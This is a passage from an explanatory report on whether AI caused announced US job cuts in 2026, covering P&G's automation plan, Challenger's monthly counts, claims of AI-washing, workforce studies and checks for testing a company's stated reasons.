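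P&G launched its automation programme, Supply Chain 3.0, in 2023, before it set the job target. Supply Chain Dive reported in April 2026 that the programme used only some AI and that the rest was more basic automation. Most of the examples involve physical work, such as machines that load and unload goods in warehouses with no staff present. In Berlin, P&G has tested a four-hour night shift run entirely by automation and robots. The finance chief, Andre Schulten, said each automated shift could raise productivity by between 15% and 60%. The wide range suggests that results depend heavily on the site.

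Schulten told an analyst that the programme was not solely AI, according to MarketBeat (2026). AI probably matters more in another part of the plan, a supply network meant to detect changes in demand and adjust production and stock. P&G has not said how many of the jobs each kind of technology would replace. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on AI layoffs in the United States, nonetheless mentions P&G's plan alongside Block's cuts.

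Costs are a reason for the plan too. P&G wants up to $10 billion in productivity savings between its 2027 and 2030 financial years, with $1.8 billion a year coming from the cost of making and delivering its products. Divided by 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, that is $115,000 to $173,000 per job. Most factory workers cost less than that, so some of the savings must come from elsewhere. P&G also expects higher commodity prices to take about $1.4 billion from its after-tax profit in the 2027 financial year alone. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the $10 billion would be new efficiency and how much would only offset such costs. Schulten said the main aim was to reinvest the savings in growth.

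This plan is separate from P&G's June 2025 plan to cut 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs over two years, and the two largely affect different workers. When it announced the June plan, the company spoke of smaller teams and broader roles, "including leveraging digitization and automation", as quoted in CBS News' *Procter & Gamble says it will cut 7,000 jobs*.

P&G may not need many layoffs to reach the new target. Over four years, a 20% reduction requires about 5.4% of the workforce to leave each year without being replaced, and a 30% reduction requires about 8.5%. If P&G's staff leave at the 5% to 6% a year that Krishna gave as normal for IBM, attrition alone would achieve the 20% reduction. A 30% reduction would require layoffs, cancelled contracts or much higher turnover.

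## Did AI cause the cuts? Counts, studies and the charge of AI-washing

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help departing staff find new work, publishes the most widely quoted count of American job cuts. The count included P&G's plan two weeks after the company announced it, and the plan probably explains most of a sudden rise in cuts attributed to AI.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

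Each month Challenger counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce, using company statements, press reports and official layoff notices. It sorts them by the reason the employer gives and has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. For November 2026 it recorded 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, two thirds of them in 2026.

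The overall totals below are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the firm's own summary.

| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |

AI's share of job cuts for the year more than quadrupled, partly because other cuts fell. AI-attributed cuts grew by 160%, while cuts for all other reasons fell by about half, from about 1,116,000 to 550,000. Government cuts fell by 92%. If the overall total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would be 12%.

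Companies may also have changed how they explain job cuts. Challenger records the stated reason and does not verify it, so an employer that said "restructuring" in 2025 and "AI" in 2026 would raise the AI figure even if it replaced no one with AI. The two categories also overlap, since a company can restructure because of AI, as Amazon's first memo suggested it was doing. BenefitsPRO (2025), however, described restructuring and closures as decisions companies would make regardless of technology.

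### Why November's figure jumped

Employers attributed more than 16 times as many job cuts to AI in November as in October, mainly because October's figure was so low. They attributed 112,713 cuts to AI from January to July, about 16,100 a month, but an average of 2,900 a month from August to October. November's figure was about 30% above the January-to-July average.

P&G's plan alone would make up between half and three quarters of the month's AI-attributed total if Challenger counted the 10,400 to 15,600 jobs that the company's percentages imply. Blumenfeld repeats those percentages without giving a number of jobs, but the other totals are consistent with that count. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380.

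The insurer Allstate, which also cited AI, could account for much of the rest. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Illinois, Allstate's home state, had 7,160. If P&G's cuts were at the top of their estimated range, the two companies could account for nearly all the cuts attributed to AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said November was different because consumer product makers and insurers were citing AI, not just technology companies. If most of the AI total came from one employer in each of those two industries, it is weak evidence of a wider trend.

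P&G also has until 2030 to carry out its plan. Spread evenly over four years, the cuts would be between 2,600 and 3,900 a year, or at most 325 a month. Many will be outside the United States, since the employees in the affected areas work in 35 countries, according to trend.at. Monthly totals built from announcements like this are bound to fluctuate, and Fortune (2025) described Challenger's data as "known to be volatile".

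### What the count misses and what it may overstate

The count mostly leaves out attrition, because a company that leaves jobs unfilled has no cuts to announce. Klarna lost about half its employees, largely through attrition. The count would also exclude its 700 outsourced agents, because they were never on its payroll.

Some job losses in insurance may have gone unannounced. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports from official figures that the industry's employment fell in November 2026 for the 13th month in a row. The decline began around November 2025, when insurers announced only 649 cuts. They may have been shrinking through attrition for most of a year before the record announcements, although this does not show that AI was the cause.

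The count can also be too high. Companies abandon plans or scale them back, as Commonwealth Bank did with its 45 job cuts. Large plans usually have several causes, but Challenger's totals by reason suggest that it records each cut under only one. If P&G's whole plan was counted under AI, the total includes jobs that more basic automation will replace.

### Official layoffs and New York's notices

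AI-attributed cuts are a small share of US layoffs. Employers laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. At that rate, the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November would be 1.2% of the monthly total, and the 142,393 for the year would be under 1% of the total for eleven months. The official figure includes people dismissed for poor work and seasonal staff whose jobs ended, so AI's share of business-driven layoffs would be somewhat higher.

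Announced cuts and actual layoffs can also move in opposite directions. While November's announcements rose by 71%, new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). This can happen because people affected by a plan for 2030 do not claim benefits in 2026.

Layoff notices are a more direct source on job cuts. Under the federal WARN Act, employers with 100 or more staff must generally give 60 days' notice of a large layoff, specifying the sites, dates and number of workers. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, counted just over 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month, about half of them at the ice cream maker Dreyer's.

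New York has its own version of the law, and since March 2025 the state's form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the layoff. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that no company, including Amazon, had yet answered yes.

These answers are in one respect more credible than a press release, because a company risks more by giving a state agency a false answer than by issuing an upbeat memo. But a company that does not want to be known for replacing people with software has good reason to leave the box empty. The question is also narrow, so an employer that removes a layer of management, or cuts salaries to pay for data centres, can truthfully answer no. The notices may therefore understate AI's role for some of the same reasons that announcements overstate it.

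### The case for AI-washing

Economists, analysts and the head of an AI company have accused some companies of AI-washing. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news, and that productivity growth would be speeding up if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. The same month Forrester said that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI application ready to do the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he added that some of the displacement was real.

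Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, similarly said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour statistics do not show AI replacing large numbers of workers. The article suggests doubting that AI is the reason for cuts when a company cannot say which work its plan redesigns, because such a plan looks much like plain cost cutting.

A company might prefer to attribute job cuts to AI because blaming weak demand would alert investors to trouble with sales, and blaming past over-hiring would mean admitting a mistake, often one made by the executives announcing the layoffs. In Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger said some industries were still correcting after the pandemic hiring boom, a description that would fit Block. Naming AI also makes a company appear ahead of its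 rivals, and advertises its products if it sells AI.

Resume.org, a CV-writing service, asked 1,000 US hiring managers about their plans for 2026, and 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial trouble. Online surveys that companies run for publicity are weak evidence, but few people would have a reason to invent this answer.

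Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). About 60% said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and a third of those had made large reductions. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use. Cutting jobs in the sincere expectation that AI will do the work is not AI-washing as defined here, because the executive has not invented the reason.

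Challenger's figures are evidence against the strongest version of the AI-washing charge, that companies blame AI simply because it is the most flattering excuse. If that were true, they should cite it steadily, but they attributed only 1,265 cuts to it in October. Employers also still admit to trouble, since market and economic conditions were the top stated reason in November for the third month running, with 25,107 cuts.

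### The replies

Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI. In 2025 Microsoft announced layoffs of about 6,000 and then 9,000 people, citing "organizational changes", while spending heavily on AI, as Fortune (2025) noted. If a company dismisses staff to free money for data centres, AI caused the layoffs even though no software took over the work. Such a company may well not mention AI, and its cuts would then be missing from counts of job cuts attributed to AI.

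The distinction makes little difference to the person who loses the job, but it affects what happens to the work. If software has taken over a task, the company no longer needs anyone to do it, but if the company has only spent the salary on computer chips, it must give the task to the remaining staff, drop it or eventually hire again.

Another reply is that public announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because an employer who wants to avoid bad publicity can leave vacancies unfilled and give the work to software without outsiders noticing. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of executives said they were hiring fewer people than usual in anticipation of AI. IBM's forecast was about this kind of reduction. On this view, some companies exaggerate AI's role while others conceal it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

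The early cases are also poor guides to what AI can do in late 2026, and doubts that were justified about a chatbot in 2024 may not apply to newer agents. Klarna's first assistant mostly looked up answers in help documents, and Commonwealth Bank expected its voice bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. By November 2026, Allstate's chief executive was telling investors that its assistant, ALLIE, had been "expanded to handle millions of service calls" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls*, 2026). The remark doesn't include a period or the share of calls that ended without a human agent. Still, Allstate has a working system in the kind of job where replacement is most plausible, which is more than Forrester found at many companies in January.

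### What the employment studies found

Studies of whole workforces don't rely on the reasons companies give for job cuts, but they can't show whether AI caused the cuts at any single company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

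Even averages this small can amount to many jobs. The United States has about 159 million people on payrolls, and 0.7% of that is 1.1 million, nearly eight times the cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026. The survey was published in February 2026, so it doesn't cover what firms did with systems released since then.

The effects on young workers look larger. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, tracked millions of workers from late 2022 to mid-2025 using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

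The study compared workers within the same firm, so over-hiring in all roles would not explain the result, though over-hiring of junior programmers in particular might. Higher interest rates, which hit technology hiring hard, are another possible cause.

*Labor market impacts of AI*, a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found a weaker version of the same pattern. It combines data on how people use Claude with the US government's household survey. Unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. But 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14% less likely to start a new job in those occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

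Most of the young people in these studies may never have been hired. Companies don't announce a cut when they leave a graduate's application unanswered, so Challenger's count is least able to detect this part of AI's effect. CFi.CN similarly wrote in December 2026 that the research showed no mass unemployment so far and a greater effect on people early in their careers.

### Why a steady total does not refute a company

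US employers lost a net 6,000 jobs in November, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to official figures reported in Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, so they were off by 96,000, more than four times the number of cuts attributed to AI that month. Block's 4,000 layoffs were about 0.0025% of US payroll employment, far too small a share to see in a national total.

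Total employment is also a net figure. If an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers with software and a hospital hires 1,000 nurses, the total does not change, but the insurer's claim is still true. The laid-off handlers may also find other work within weeks. Magrini says there is no mass replacement in the labour data. That is good evidence against the idea that AI is replacing office workers en masse across the country, but almost no evidence about whether Allstate's assistant answers the phone. Likewise, one company's well-documented success does not show that the economy is losing jobs.

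### Testing a company's claim

National figures cannot show whether AI caused a particular company's cuts, so a reader has to examine the individual announcement. The easiest check is whether the system was in use before the cut. Before launch, a company can only forecast how much work the system will do, and phrases such as "will enable" and "as we adopt" usually indicate a forecast. Even a tool already in use may do too little work to explain the cuts, so it helps to divide the work it does by the number of jobs cut. For Commonwealth Bank, the result was 44 calls a week per job.

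The jobs cut should also be ones whose work the system does. If a company credits a customer service assistant and then lays off architects, recruiters and middle managers, the layoffs have some other cause. P&G meets this test fairly well, since both its automation and the jobs it plans to cut are in factories and warehouses. But this supports a claim about automation in general, much of which is not AI.

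It takes longer to find out whether output and quality held up. Any shrinking company has fewer staff handling less business, so the useful figure is staff or cost per unit of work, such as Klarna's service costs per $1,000 of purchases. Quality needs its own measures, such as separate scores for simple and complex cases, which Klarna has not published. If a company publishes these measures for the periods before and after the cut, others can check its claim. Overtime and managers answering phones are signs that people still have to do the work of those who left.

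Finally, a reader can check a year later whether the company refilled the jobs or moved them, since job advertisements and many contractors' client lists are public. If the same roles reappear under a new title, in a cheaper country or on a contractor's payroll, the company still needed people to do the work. But a company may rehire a few specialists for difficult cases even if AI really has replaced people on routine ones, so the number of jobs that reappear matters as well as their titles.
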